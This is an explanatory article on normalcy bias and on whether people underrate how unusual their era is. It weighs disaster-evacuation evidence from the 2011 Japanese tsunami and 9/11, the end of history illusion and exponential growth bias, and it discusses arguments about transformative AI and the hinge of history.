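# Normalcy Bias and Underrating How Unusual One's Own Era Is

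## What does it mean to underrate one's own era?

Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down signs that a serious disruption is coming or under way. It is one of several ways people underrate how unusual their circumstances are. Others include expecting the coming decades to resemble the last few, growing used to rapid change, and living through a historical turning point without noticing it. The opposite error, thinking one's own time more important than other times, is called chronocentrism.

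History has clear examples of both. In the 1830s and 1840s William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher from New York State, taught that the Book of Daniel predicted Christ's return between March 1843 and March 1844. When March 1844 passed, his followers recalculated and settled on October 22. WGBH (2015), the Boston public broadcaster, puts their number at 50,000 nationwide. Some had given up their possessions, and grown men wept when Christ did not return that day.

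Half a century earlier, people in England had made the reverse mistake. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley writes that an ordinary man of the 1790s would have had no doubt that a revolution was going on in France, but would have been astonished to learn that he was living through another one, which later generations would think far more important. Even the leading classical economists, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, dismissed the possibility of what we now call the Industrial Revolution. They had good reason to, since the supply of land was fixed and all earlier growth had eventually run into that limit.

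The two cases differ in more than direction. The Millerites were a small minority in a country of about 17 million, and many of their neighbours jeered at them, whereas Wrigley describes a blindness that nearly everybody shared. The Millerites had also named a date, so they learned of their mistake the next morning, while an English shopkeeper in the 1790s could not have discovered his on any particular day.

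### Chronocentrism and its opposite

Jib Fowles, an American scholar, introduced the word chronocentrism in 1974 for the belief that one's own time matters more than others. Tom Standage, a journalist at *The Economist*, later used it more narrowly, for the egotism of supposing that one's own generation is "poised on the very cusp of history". A Victorian who thought his age the finest there had ever been, but expected nothing dramatic to follow, would fit Fowles's definition but not Standage's.

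Standage's *The Victorian Internet*, a history of the telegraph, draws many parallels with the internet age. The reviewer in Times Higher Education (*19th-century cyberspace*, 1998) noted that readers enjoy such books because finding that something old resembles something new comfortingly suggests that nothing is ever really new. That idea helps counter chronocentrism, but it can also lead people to miss a real novelty.

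One well-known finding fits both errors. The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, or how much they would change over the next. At every age, people reported a lot of past change and predicted little future change. The economist Marc Bellemare (2013), in *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*, took this as strong evidence for chronocentrism, because people seemed to regard the present as a watershed. But they also predicted that the future would be much like the present, as someone about to miss a change would. The study also asked people only about themselves, so it is weak evidence of how they judge their century.

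The opposite of chronocentrism has no equally settled name. "Normalcy bias" is the closest, but the term comes from the study of disasters and describes how people respond to warnings better than how they judge eras. For forecasts, the plainer term is "status-quo expectation", a prediction that the future will be much like the present. Such a prediction is often correct. It differs from status quo bias, which is a preference for keeping things as they are, so someone who wants upheaval may still expect none.

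### What a person can underrate

A family that hears a flood siren and carries on with dinner is underrating the chance of a sudden disaster. Its judgement is about the next few hours or days, so it soon finds out whether the judgement was right.

The pace of change is harder to see. Wrigley, in an article for the economics site VoxEU, defines the Industrial Revolution by growth fast enough to double output every half-century or less. Doubling in fifty years takes growth of about 1.4 percent a year, which one bad harvest could hide. Yet over a lifetime, that growth lets people confidently expect to live much better than their grandparents. Faster growth can fool people too. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the philosopher William MacAskill recalled January and February 2020, when anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could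 work out that it would dramatically change the world. He said the awkward part was accepting that if that one trend held, the larger and more familiar trends had to break.

Nobody can observe how the present ranks in all of history, because the comparison includes every century still to come. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin more than two thousand years ago, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill offers the line as an example of people overrating the importance of their own time. Qin did unify China, in 221 BC, so Li Si was right that something enormous was within reach, but he could not have known how the moment ranked against all others.

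People can get one of these judgements right and another wrong. A man may leave town at the first flood warning and yet believe that his grandchildren will live much as he does. So the claim that people underrate how unusual their century is needs its own argument, beyond proof that they ignore sirens.

### False alarms and misses

People can misjudge how unusual an event or era is in two ways. They can raise a false alarm by taking an ordinary one for exceptional, as the Millerites did, or commit a miss by taking an exceptional one for ordinary, as the English of the 1790s did.

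The maker of a smoke detector has to decide how much smoke should set it off. With the same sensor, a lower threshold catches more fires but causes more false alarms. Only a better sensor can reduce both missed fires and false alarms. Since a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm, a sensible maker sets the threshold low and accepts that most alarms will be false. A long record of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that the threshold was set badly.

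Judgements about eras are similar. A commentator who never calls a decade a turning point will be right about most decades but wrong about the few that matter most, while one who calls every decade a turning point will never miss one. But the two kinds of error are closer in harm than they are with smoke. Bellemare gives the example of the world population passing seven billion. People who believe that humanity has crossed a threshold into permanent famine may support drastic limits on how many children others can have, which would harm families needlessly if the belief is a false alarm.

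People also prepare for events they do not expect, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. Someone who urges preparation for an upheaval may therefore not think it likely.

### Priors and Bayes factors

How much an alarm should change someone's opinion depends on two numbers, the prior and the Bayes factor. The prior is the probability the person gives to a claim before counting the evidence. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of that evidence, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

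Suppose the prior probability of a fire in a building on any given night is 1 in 1,000. The detector sounds on 90 percent of nights with a fire and 1 percent of nights without one, so an alarm has a Bayes factor of 90. Over 100,000 nights there will be 100 fires, and the detector will catch 90 of them. It will also sound on 999 of the 99,900 nights without a fire. So 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about one in twelve, will occur on nights with a fire.

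Odds give the same answer more quickly. The odds of a fire start at 1 to 999, and the alarm multiplies them by 90, making them 90 to 999. A fire is now about eighty times more likely, but there is still probably no fire. In a fireworks factory where a fire started one night in ten, the chance of a fire after the same alarm would be about 91 percent. Two people can therefore hear the same alarm, agree on how reliable it is, and reach opposite conclusions because they started with different priors.

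For scale, MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that barely meets the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, under reasonable assumptions. Statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive".

### Transformative AI and the hinge of history

Arguments about artificial intelligence often conflate two claims about the present, the first of which is that AI will be transformative. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one that an AI system could meet in any of several ways. One was to do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Another was to do everything human scientists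 do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.

Readers tend to imagine a smaller change than the one intended. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributes part of the confusion to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution." He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change after the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

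Even so, the test is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) set a stricter standard, repeating Karnofsky's wording but also requiring that machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They judge that the transformation has not yet happened, though they think a massive one might come soon. They call the economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding, probably because firms take time to adopt AI and reorganise.

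The other claim is the hinge of history hypothesis, that we live at the most influential time ever. The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill made the idea precise by defining a time's influence as the amount of good a person could expect to do by spending a given quantity of resources then rather than investing them for later. By this definition, people can live through a period that changes everything and still have little influence. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who lived at a pivotal moment and had the chance to shape the whole human future, but was not influential because they had no means of knowing it. The Englishman of the 1790s was in much the same position.

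The priors also differ greatly. Karnofsky points out that two transitions of the scale he has in mind have occurred in the last 10,000 years or so. As a crude starting point, that gives any one century about a one in fifty chance of containing such a transition, from whatever cause. MacAskill bases his prior for the hinge hypothesis on treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million, and a longer future would make it smaller.

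Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise a claim's probability from one in fifty to about two in three, but it would raise the hinge hypothesis only from one in 100 million to one in a million. Raising the hinge hypothesis to even one in ten would take a Bayes factor of roughly 10 million, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology come anywhere near that. He adds that a person who finds them convincing should suspect an error in their own reasoning.

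The tiny prior is disputed, and the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed one that gives people early in history a better chance. MacAskill replies that, under Ord's prior, the most influential people would very likely already be dead. He grants that today's growth is strange. Even at 2 percent a year, 10,000 years of growth would leave an economy 10<sup>19</sup> times the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace must be temporary. But that makes the whole period of fast growth special, and the most influential moment could come in a later century of that period.

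A convincing case that AI will be transformative therefore goes only a small part of the way towards establishing the hinge hypothesis. The argument usually adds a premise MacAskill calls value lock-in, that advanced AI will let whoever controls it fix their values in place indefinitely. In the 2025 interview he was much less sceptical than before, citing the rapid growth in computing power, better algorithms and AI's scores on tests of machine-learning research. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special, since AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. These are reasons to expect transformative AI soon, but they support the hinge hypothesis only to the extent that one accepts lock-in or something like it.

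If people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time, a widespread feeling that AI will remake the world should count for less as evidence. The same is true of a widespread feeling that AI won't remake the world if people tend to miss upheavals. Without knowing which way people usually err, nobody can say what Bayes factor to assign to either feeling.

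## What is normalcy bias, and how strong is the evidence for it?

The best evidence on whether people underrate danger comes from disasters, because researchers can ask survivors what they expected and compare that with what happened minutes or hours later. Sociologists did this long before "normalcy bias" became a popular term.

### A term from disaster research

The sociologist Thomas Drabek reviewed several decades of fieldwork in *Human System Responses to Disaster* (1986) and reported that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. In a 1994 paper on helping disaster victims, Haim Omer and Nahman Alon defined normalcy bias as underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would bring. They paired it with an "abnormalcy bias", underestimating how well victims can function afterwards, which popular accounts usually leave out.

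Japanese researchers have a similar phrase, *seijōka no henken*, roughly "the prejudice of normalisation". After a strong earthquake off Miyagi prefecture in May 2003, Katada, Kodama and colleagues surveyed residents of the port of Kesennuma and found that only 1.7 percent had evacuated with a tsunami in mind. They blamed normalcy bias, along with overreliance on official warnings and a fixed idea of what a tsunami looks like, based on earlier ones. No destructive wave came that day, so staying at home harmed no one.

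These researchers propose that people who hear a siren or feel the ground shake first interpret it in the light of past sirens and tremors, which came to nothing. They then go through milling, the checking and conferring people do between receiving a warning and acting on it. They look out of the window, turn on the radio and ask the neighbours. They leave only after this, sometimes too late. Drabek found in 2001 that most people told to evacuate consult four or more sources before deciding.

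Kono, Okuno and Yamaura (2021), in *Regional Differences in Cognitive Dissonance in Evacuation Behavior*, propose a motive for normalcy bias. After a big earthquake, a person holds two uncomfortable thoughts, that a tsunami may kill them and that leaving may be an overreaction. Believing that the danger is small relieves the discomfort. In their model, someone who stays chooses a believed probability of death, p, that minimizes the sum of dread and the fear of misjudging. Dread is p(A + D), where A is the harm from anxiety and D the harm from death. The fear of misjudging is γq/p, where q is the true probability and γ measures resistance to self-deception. The sum is smallest when p = √(γq/(A + D)), so a fourfold rise in the true danger only doubles the believed danger. The economists inferred people's anxiety from who left and who stayed, without observing what anyone believed, so their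 model describes a possible mechanism for normalcy bias but isn't independent evidence for it.

### The tsunami of March 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) covers towns mostly on bays. Waves of 10 to 20 metres reached these towns some 30 to 40 minutes after the shaking stopped. Safe ground was generally 5 to 20 minutes away on foot, so most people who could walk had time to reach it. About 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster.

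Several teams asked survivors what they had done. Japan's Cabinet Office and two other agencies interviewed evacuees in shelters and temporary housing in July 2011. For a much larger Cabinet Office survey (2012), staff took questionnaires to homes in 27 municipalities, and 11,400 of the 13,646 people approached replied. Ando and colleagues talked to survivors at length but warned that their sample was too small to represent the whole coast. Giancarlos Troncoso Parady of the University of Tokyo and his colleagues analysed another large survey, as Carolyn Crist reported for Reuters Health in 2018. Kono and colleagues used answers that the transport ministry had collected.

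| Survey | Who answered | Who left |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, July 2011 | 870 evacuees | 57% at once, 31% after doing something else, 11% as the wave closed in |
| Cabinet Office, 2012 | 11,400 residents | 79% by that evening |
| Ando and colleagues | 150 survivors in six cities | 31% made for higher ground as their first action |
| Troncoso Parady and colleagues, in Crist | 6,600 residents | 68% promptly |
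| Kono and colleagues | 8,369 residents of 22 municipalities | from 48% in one municipality to 92% in another |

Part of the spread comes from how the questions were worded, since "as your first action" is a stricter test than "by that evening". Location matters as well. The 2012 report also includes, for comparison, an online survey in which only 19 percent of people in areas that flooded, or that planners expected to flood, had evacuated. But about three in ten of those who stayed said they did so because they were a long way from the north-east.

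Expectations were lower than these figures suggest. In the 2012 survey, 28 percent of residents recalled thinking, during or just after the shaking, that a tsunami would certainly reach the place where they were. Another 27 percent thought one might, 15 percent thought it probably wouldn't, and 29 percent hardly considered it. *A Survey-based Assessment of the Role of the Media in Disaster-stricken Areas* (Hashimoto, 2013) reported that only 8 percent of a random sample of Sendai residents, surveyed in September 2011, had thought a catastrophic tsunami could happen. Hashimoto saw a deep normalcy bias in this, especially in households with small children or frail relatives. But most of Sendai's roughly one million people live well back from the shore, and a person there can rightly expect to stay dry without imagining what is happening at the coast.

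People also did not always act on their beliefs. Of the 496 people in the July 2011 interviews who left at once, 41 percent had thought that no tsunami would reach them. About a quarter of these doubters left because a relative or neighbour suggested it, and about a fifth because they saw neighbours leaving.

#### Past tsunamis, seawalls and neighbours

Ando and colleagues asked 103 people why they had not left immediately. The most common answer, given by 46 percent, was that they expected a small tsunami, and 39 percent had gone to check on family or neighbours. Of the 52 people who explained why they expected a small one, about half cited the 1960 tsunami, which crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile. Some remembered the sea rising slowly, like water filling a swimming pool. Forty-two percent cited earlier warnings after which little had happened, and a third cited the breakwaters.

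Troncoso Parady's team estimated that the odds of leaving promptly were 30 percent lower where the seawall was higher than the latest official wave forecast. In Kamaishi, which had a huge breakwater across the mouth of its bay, the president of an ironworks heard a forecast of three metres and let his employees go home. The wave reached ten metres. He later told Ando's team that with an accurate warning he would never have sent them home, because there was high ground just behind the factory.

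Neighbours influenced people both to leave and to stay, but mostly to leave. In the 2012 survey, 27 percent of those who evacuated did so partly because people nearby urged them to, and 17 percent partly because they saw others leaving. Of the much smaller number who stayed, 13 percent said one reason was that the people around them were not evacuating. Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake*, modelled the answers of 10,384 survivors. The share of a city's residents who evacuated at first seemed to influence a person about as much as hearing the warning did. But people in the same city also face the same danger, and when the researchers tried to correct for that, the neighbours' influence fell to about a third of the warning's. Their model explained only a small part of who left and who stayed.

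A comparison of two districts in Rikuzentakata suggests that everyday surroundings affect how alert people are to a tsunami. The waves were 12 to 15 metres high in both. In Hirota, where people can see the sea from almost everywhere, 16 of the 20 people Ando's team interviewed ran uphill straight after the shaking, and about 2 percent of the population died. In Takada, where at least 16 percent died, buildings, breakwaters and a railway hid the sea, and several residents said they had not realised how near it was. Takada also lies on a wide plain, further from the hills, and the wave destroyed many of its official shelters, so alertness does not explain all of the difference in deaths.

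According to the July 2011 interviews, the wave caught about half of the people who were still busy with other things when it approached, compared with 5 percent of those who had left at once.

### The World Trade Center and the smoke-filled room

On September 11, 2001, people in the twin towers were alerted by an explosion and, for some, smoke, rather than a siren. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigated the collapse, interviewed about a thousand survivors. Amanda Ripley, a journalist who drew on that work for *Time* magazine in 2005, reported that they waited six minutes on average before heading for the stairs, and some waited half an hour. Many gathered their belongings or shut down their computers. NIST concluded that people spent the delay mainly seeking information, making sense of what had happened and getting ready to go.

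The same investigation contains evidence against a general refusal to believe in danger. The first plane hit the north tower at 8:46 and the second hit the south tower at 9:03. In between, an announcement told people in the south tower that their building was secure and they could return to their offices. Even so, by 9:03 about three-quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor, the lowest floor the second plane struck, had gone below it. Across both towers, about 99 percent of the people below the impact floors got out.

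A 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley has become the standard illustration of people ignoring an emergency, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used it in arguments about artificial intelligence. Male students at Columbia University filled in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported it, half of them within about two minutes of noticing. When a student sat with two actors who looked at the smoke and went on writing, only one in ten reported it. Eight other groups had three real participants each, and someone reported the smoke within the six minutes allowed in only three of those groups. If each student had behaved as he would have alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke in 98 percent of groups.

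Most of the students who kept quiet had decided that the smoke was not from a fire. They suggested steam or air-conditioning vapour, and a couple thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Each student had taken the others' calm as information about the smoke, although the others knew no more than he did. The experiment was small, and students in a laboratory have some reason to assume that they will be kept safe. It also gives little support to the idea that every individual has such a bias, since three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke.

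### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Websites often say that 70 or 80 percent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. The claim traces back to a 2013 article by Esther Inglis-Arkell on the science site io9, which lists four sources. One is Omer and Alon's paper, which defines the bias but does not measure how common it is. Two others are a study of deaths in the 1991 Bangladesh cyclone and a volume on natural risk in Europe. The fourth, Ripley's article, has the closest figure, reporting that at least 70 percent of the World Trade Center survivors spoke with other people before trying to leave.

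That figure counts milling. A woman who asks a colleague what the bang was may already be convinced that something is badly wrong, and the answer may send her to the stairs. A 1951 estimate by the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst may have added to the confusion. He estimated that about three-quarters of people are stunned and bewildered when a disaster strikes, but he was describing shock during the event, and people in shock have not necessarily disbelieved a warning. Neither figure supports the claim. In the Japanese data, the figure closest to 80 percent is the share of residents who evacuated, which was 79 percent.

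### Was the delay a bias?

Calling a judgement biased implies that people could have done better with the information they had. On March 11 that information was poor. In its first warning, three minutes after the earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency put the magnitude at only 7.9 and forecast waves of six metres in Miyagi and three in Iwate and Fukushima. It raised the forecast at 15:14 and again at 15:30, but by then most people had no means of hearing it. The effect on seawall towns suggests that people died because of this mistake, since a resident behind a five-metre wall who heard "three metres" had a reasonable argument for staying. But only 4 of the 52 people who told Ando's team why they had expected a small tsunami cited the warning, and in the 2012 survey only 2.5 percent of those who stayed said that the forecast height was low.

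Many others got no warning because the earthquake cut the power. In the 2012 survey, 29 percent of people had neither seen nor heard the major tsunami warning, so they cannot have disbelieved it. Of the 369 people in the July 2011 interviews who did receive it, 79 percent felt they needed to evacuate, which is hard to reconcile with Drabek's claim that disbelief comes first. But the shaking was itself a warning. Of Ando's interviewees, 97 percent called it the strongest and longest they had ever felt, and most of them did something else before heading for high ground. In Sendai, Hashimoto found that warnings had failed to reach 32 percent of those who did not expect a catastrophe, so a missing warning cannot explain why the other 68 percent did not expect one.

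False alarms are a better excuse for not evacuating. The Meteorological Agency had issued 15 tsunami warnings or alerts for Japan in the previous four years, and most of the waves were small or negligible. People quickly learn to discount such warnings. A text for schools by the Hyogo Prefectural Board of Education describes two warnings in Hokkaido two months apart. In November 2006, 46.7 percent of residents evacuated. In January 2007 only 31.8 percent did, and those who stayed said the earlier wave had been small. Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Survival-oriented personality factors are associated with various types of social support* describes a questionnaire sent to 3,600 randomly chosen residents of four cities in Miyagi, of whom 1,412 replied. In a separate analysis of those answers, people who had once evacuated unnecessarily were more likely to have sensed the risk in 2011.

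As with the smoke detector, though, a low chance of danger is not a good reason to ignore the alarm. The disaster researcher Hiroaki Yoshii calculated how much time it would take to leave at every warning. Warnings come at most every five or ten years, and a great tsunami perhaps once a century, so a resident who always leaves will make 10 to 20 trips for each one that matters. At about ten minutes a trip, saving their life would take 100 to 200 minutes in total. A resident who put the chance of a deadly wave at one in twenty might have judged the odds well and still made a terrible decision by staying. Studies that record only who left cannot show whether those who stayed misjudged the odds or judged them well and decided badly.

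Milling also looks more sensible in the data than in popular accounts. In the 2012 survey, 57 percent of the people who were certain of a tsunami tried to get information about it, compared with 21 percent of those who had hardly thought of one. Those who were certain also left sooner. Among people who could say when they set off, 33 percent of those who were certain had left within five minutes, compared with 13 percent of those who had hardly thought of a tsunami. Residents who heard from more people were more likely to believe that a tsunami was coming. Much of the remaining delay was spent on other people. Those who left after doing something else most often said that they had gone to find or fetch relatives, or had returned home. These choices were often fatal, but going to fetch a child from school does not mean that a parent has dismissed the danger.

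All these surveys leave out the people who died. Ishiwatari and Arakida, in *Evacuation*, a World Bank briefing, estimate that about 602,000 people were in the flooded areas and 582,000 of them escaped. Even if all 20,000 victims had stayed put, including them would lower a figure of 79 percent by less than three points, so leaving them out has little effect on estimates of how many people stayed. It matters far more for explaining why people died. Weathernews (2015), a Japanese forecasting company, asked its users about both survivors and people who had died. It found that the dead had waited an average of 21 minutes before leaving and the living 19, a small gap based on second-hand accounts. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* avoids the problem by using information that older people in the city of Iwanuma had given before the disaster. Those with symptoms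 of depression were more likely to die that day. So, it seems, were those with stronger social ties, possibly because they had tried to help others. Errors of memory probably also hide some of the bias in the surveys, because survivors who know what happened may wrongly recall having expected it.

In Kesennuma, 1.7 percent of residents evacuated with a tsunami in mind after the 2003 earthquake, while 84 percent of the 817 residents in Kono's data evacuated after the 2011 earthquake. The surveys used different questions and samples, but differences in wording could not explain so large a gap. People responded to how violent the shaking was and to how many others were evacuating. Many of them expected too small a wave because every tsunami they remembered had been smaller. That error is dangerous, but it is much narrower than a fixed tendency to deny disaster.

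### From minutes to decades

Unlike someone on a beach after an earthquake, a person judging their own century has no violent physical cue and no easy, obvious response. They also aren't under the time pressure that explains some of the worst decisions in 2011. People can confer for years about the direction of history, so if milling usually improves judgement, they should do better over decades than over minutes.

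Heavy rain is a closer parallel, because it builds up without any single moment of alarm. Hiroshima prefecture ran a long campaign after a landslide killed dozens there in 2014, and *Can nudges save lives?* reports that the share of residents who had checked their shelters and routes rose from 13 percent in 2015 to 57 percent in 2018. During the torrential rain of 2018, 0.74 percent evacuated. Most people in the prefecture were not in the path of a flood or landslide, so the low rate does not mean that 99 percent were wrong to stay, but more than a hundred people died. The early weeks of COVID-19 had a similar gradual build-up.

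The experts' error is the part of the 2011 story most relevant to people judging their own century, who also have to work from a short record. Japan's official earthquake forecasters had divided the seabed off the north-east into segments, using about 400 years of records, and assumed that each would rupture largely on its own. They gave a 99 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi within 30 years. Planners used these forecasts to draw hazard maps and choose shelters. In the bays Ando's team studied, the expected waves were between a third and a tenth of the height of the real ones. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC, 2017) counts at least 101 official evacuation sites that the tsunami flooded, sweeping away people who had followed instructions. Geologists think that an earthquake of similar size may have struck the region in 869, long before the 400-year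 record began. The forecasters were calm, trained and unhurried, and they still assumed that recent experience covered the full range of what could happen.

Experience also fades. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 people in the three worst-hit prefectures, reported in *Disaster Awareness Waning in Areas Struck by 2011 Earthquake and Tsunami* (2023), 77 percent thought that awareness of disasters had declined at least somewhat in the twelve years since. But in Aneyoshi, a district of the city of Miyako, survivors of the 1933 tsunami had preserved the lesson by putting up a stone telling their descendants never to build below it. In 2011 villagers working on the shore ran up the path towards the stone, and the wave stopped 70 metres short of it. The survivors could leave this warning because the sea had already destroyed the village twice, in 1896 and 1933. People in England in the 1790s had no such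 warning about industrial revolutions, because there had never been one before.

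## Why do people expect the future to resemble the present, and stop noticing change?

Japan's official earthquake forecasters expected the next thirty years to resemble the previous four hundred. Most forecasts make a similar assumption, and it usually works. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people rely on it too heavily by comparing people's predictions about their own lives, growing quantities and national economies with what happened.

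Status quo bias, the tendency to stick with whatever option one already has, is easy to confuse with expecting the future to resemble the present. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this bias by asking some participants to imagine inheriting cash and deciding where to invest it, and others to imagine inheriting money that was already in one of the same investments. More people chose an investment when the money was already there. But an heir who leaves the money in place may have no idea which way the market will go, so the bias has no bearing on whether people underrate how unusual their own era is.

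### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a set of studies of more than 19,000 people, who remembered changing a lot but expected to change little. For the largest study, the psychologists recruited 7,519 adults through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Each filled in a short personality questionnaire twice, once as they were now and once either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The psychologists compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, because both describe the decade from 30 to 40. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. Another 2,717 people showed the same gap for their values, and 7,130 more showed it for preferences such as their favourite food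 and music and the name of their best friend.

In the smallest study, with 170 people, the illusion affected how much people said they would pay for a concert. One group said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The other group said they would pay an average of $80 to see, in the coming week, the band they had liked best ten years ago.

Quoidbach and colleagues suggested two causes but tested neither. People like who they are and may not want to think about becoming someone else. Imagining a change is also harder than remembering one, and people may mistake that difficulty for a sign that the change is unlikely. If the second cause is real, it should affect judgements of history too. An English shopkeeper in the 1790s could remember the changes of his youth, but he would have had to imagine the railway age from scratch.

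#### Objections

The gap between memories and predictions could come from errors in either, so the psychologists compared both with a long-running survey of Americans, in which 3,808 adults had answered a personality questionnaire in the mid-1990s and again about nine years later. Agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.52, where 1 means no change. Among the French viewers, agreement with their present personalities was 0.51 for the personalities they remembered and 0.65 for the ones they predicted. This suggested that people remembered their past personalities accurately but predicted too little change. However, the two surveys used different questionnaires, and Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, complained that nobody had followed the people who made the predictions to see how much they changed.

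Jarrett also relayed a deeper objection, that people may be sure they will change without knowing in which direction. If they could become either shyer or more outgoing, their present score is the best prediction they can make. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made the same point about preferences, as the journalist David Berreby reported. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40 percent chance of changing within ten years. The best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person answers "same" five times. On average, two of the five will change, so the person will appear to show the illusion despite having guessed as well as anyone could.

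The study's supplement gives some support to this objection. Participants had first answered the questions about preferences on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express doubt. The researchers then reduced the answers to "same" or "different". The coefficient measuring the gap between predictors and rememberers was 0.19 on the reduced scale but only 0.06 on the original. So reducing the answers to two options seems to account for much of the gap, though not all of it. Another 1,163 people answered a question about how much they would "change as a person", which largely avoids this problem, and they too expected less change than older people remembered.

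Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, provided the follow-up that Jarrett wanted. In the same American survey, 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years' time, then rated their lives again about nine years later. About 36 percent had expected too little change, 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had expected too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion does not describe most people. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same data and found strong support for the illusion.

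Both sides had the arithmetic right. When Busseri and Harris (2020) repeated their critics' analysis in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, they found that people had predicted an average change in life satisfaction of 0.82 points, up or down, and the actual average was 0.97. But people also got the direction wrong. Those in their thirties, forties and fifties expected their lives to improve more than they did, and those in their seventies expected too much decline. The 0.15-point gap between predicted and actual change is small, and some of it may be noise. A person's mood on the day affects any rating, so two ratings made nine years apart will differ somewhat even if the person's life hasn't changed. Predicted change is less affected by this because people give their prediction and present rating in the same sitting. The comparison of 0.52 with 0.65 has the same weakness.

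Later work suggests that the illusion is less general than it first seemed. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked 140 students about the past ten years or the next ten. The students expected to become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, although most remembered little change in those traits. For openness and extraversion, they remembered more change than they expected. Long-term studies find roughly the changes the students described, so the students seem to have known how people their age usually develop. Young (2021), in *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change*, reported that Americans seem especially prone to the illusion, which suggests that culture has some influence.

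*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest check of people's beliefs about change. It compared 887 Americans' estimates of how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90 with eight long-term studies of 166,971 people in four countries. The participants rated extraversion as the most stable of all 25 characteristics, but in the long-term data it had the sixth-largest net change of 32. They did expect plenty of change in health and income, and the researchers concluded that the mistaken belief in stability seems to be specific to personality. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people have a general habit of expecting things to stay as they are.

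### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series and found that their estimates were far too low. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up, gives a typical example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971, 7 in 1972, 20 in 1973, 55 in 1974 and 148 in 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Many readers find that hard to believe, but they have much less trouble with the same series in reverse, falling from 22,026 to 3.

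*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives the model that fitted the 1975 results. If the true series multiplies by e<sup>b</sup> at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by αe<sup>βb</sup>, where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In the example, b is 1, so a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by about 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and would predict roughly 400 for 1980, about a fiftieth of the right answer. This person expects steady growth but underestimates its speed, and, as the title indicates, seeing more of the series does not correct the error.

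In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). The estimates formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they understated the growth by 45.7 percent. The participants were describing days they had just lived through, so they had failed to notice change as well as to predict it.

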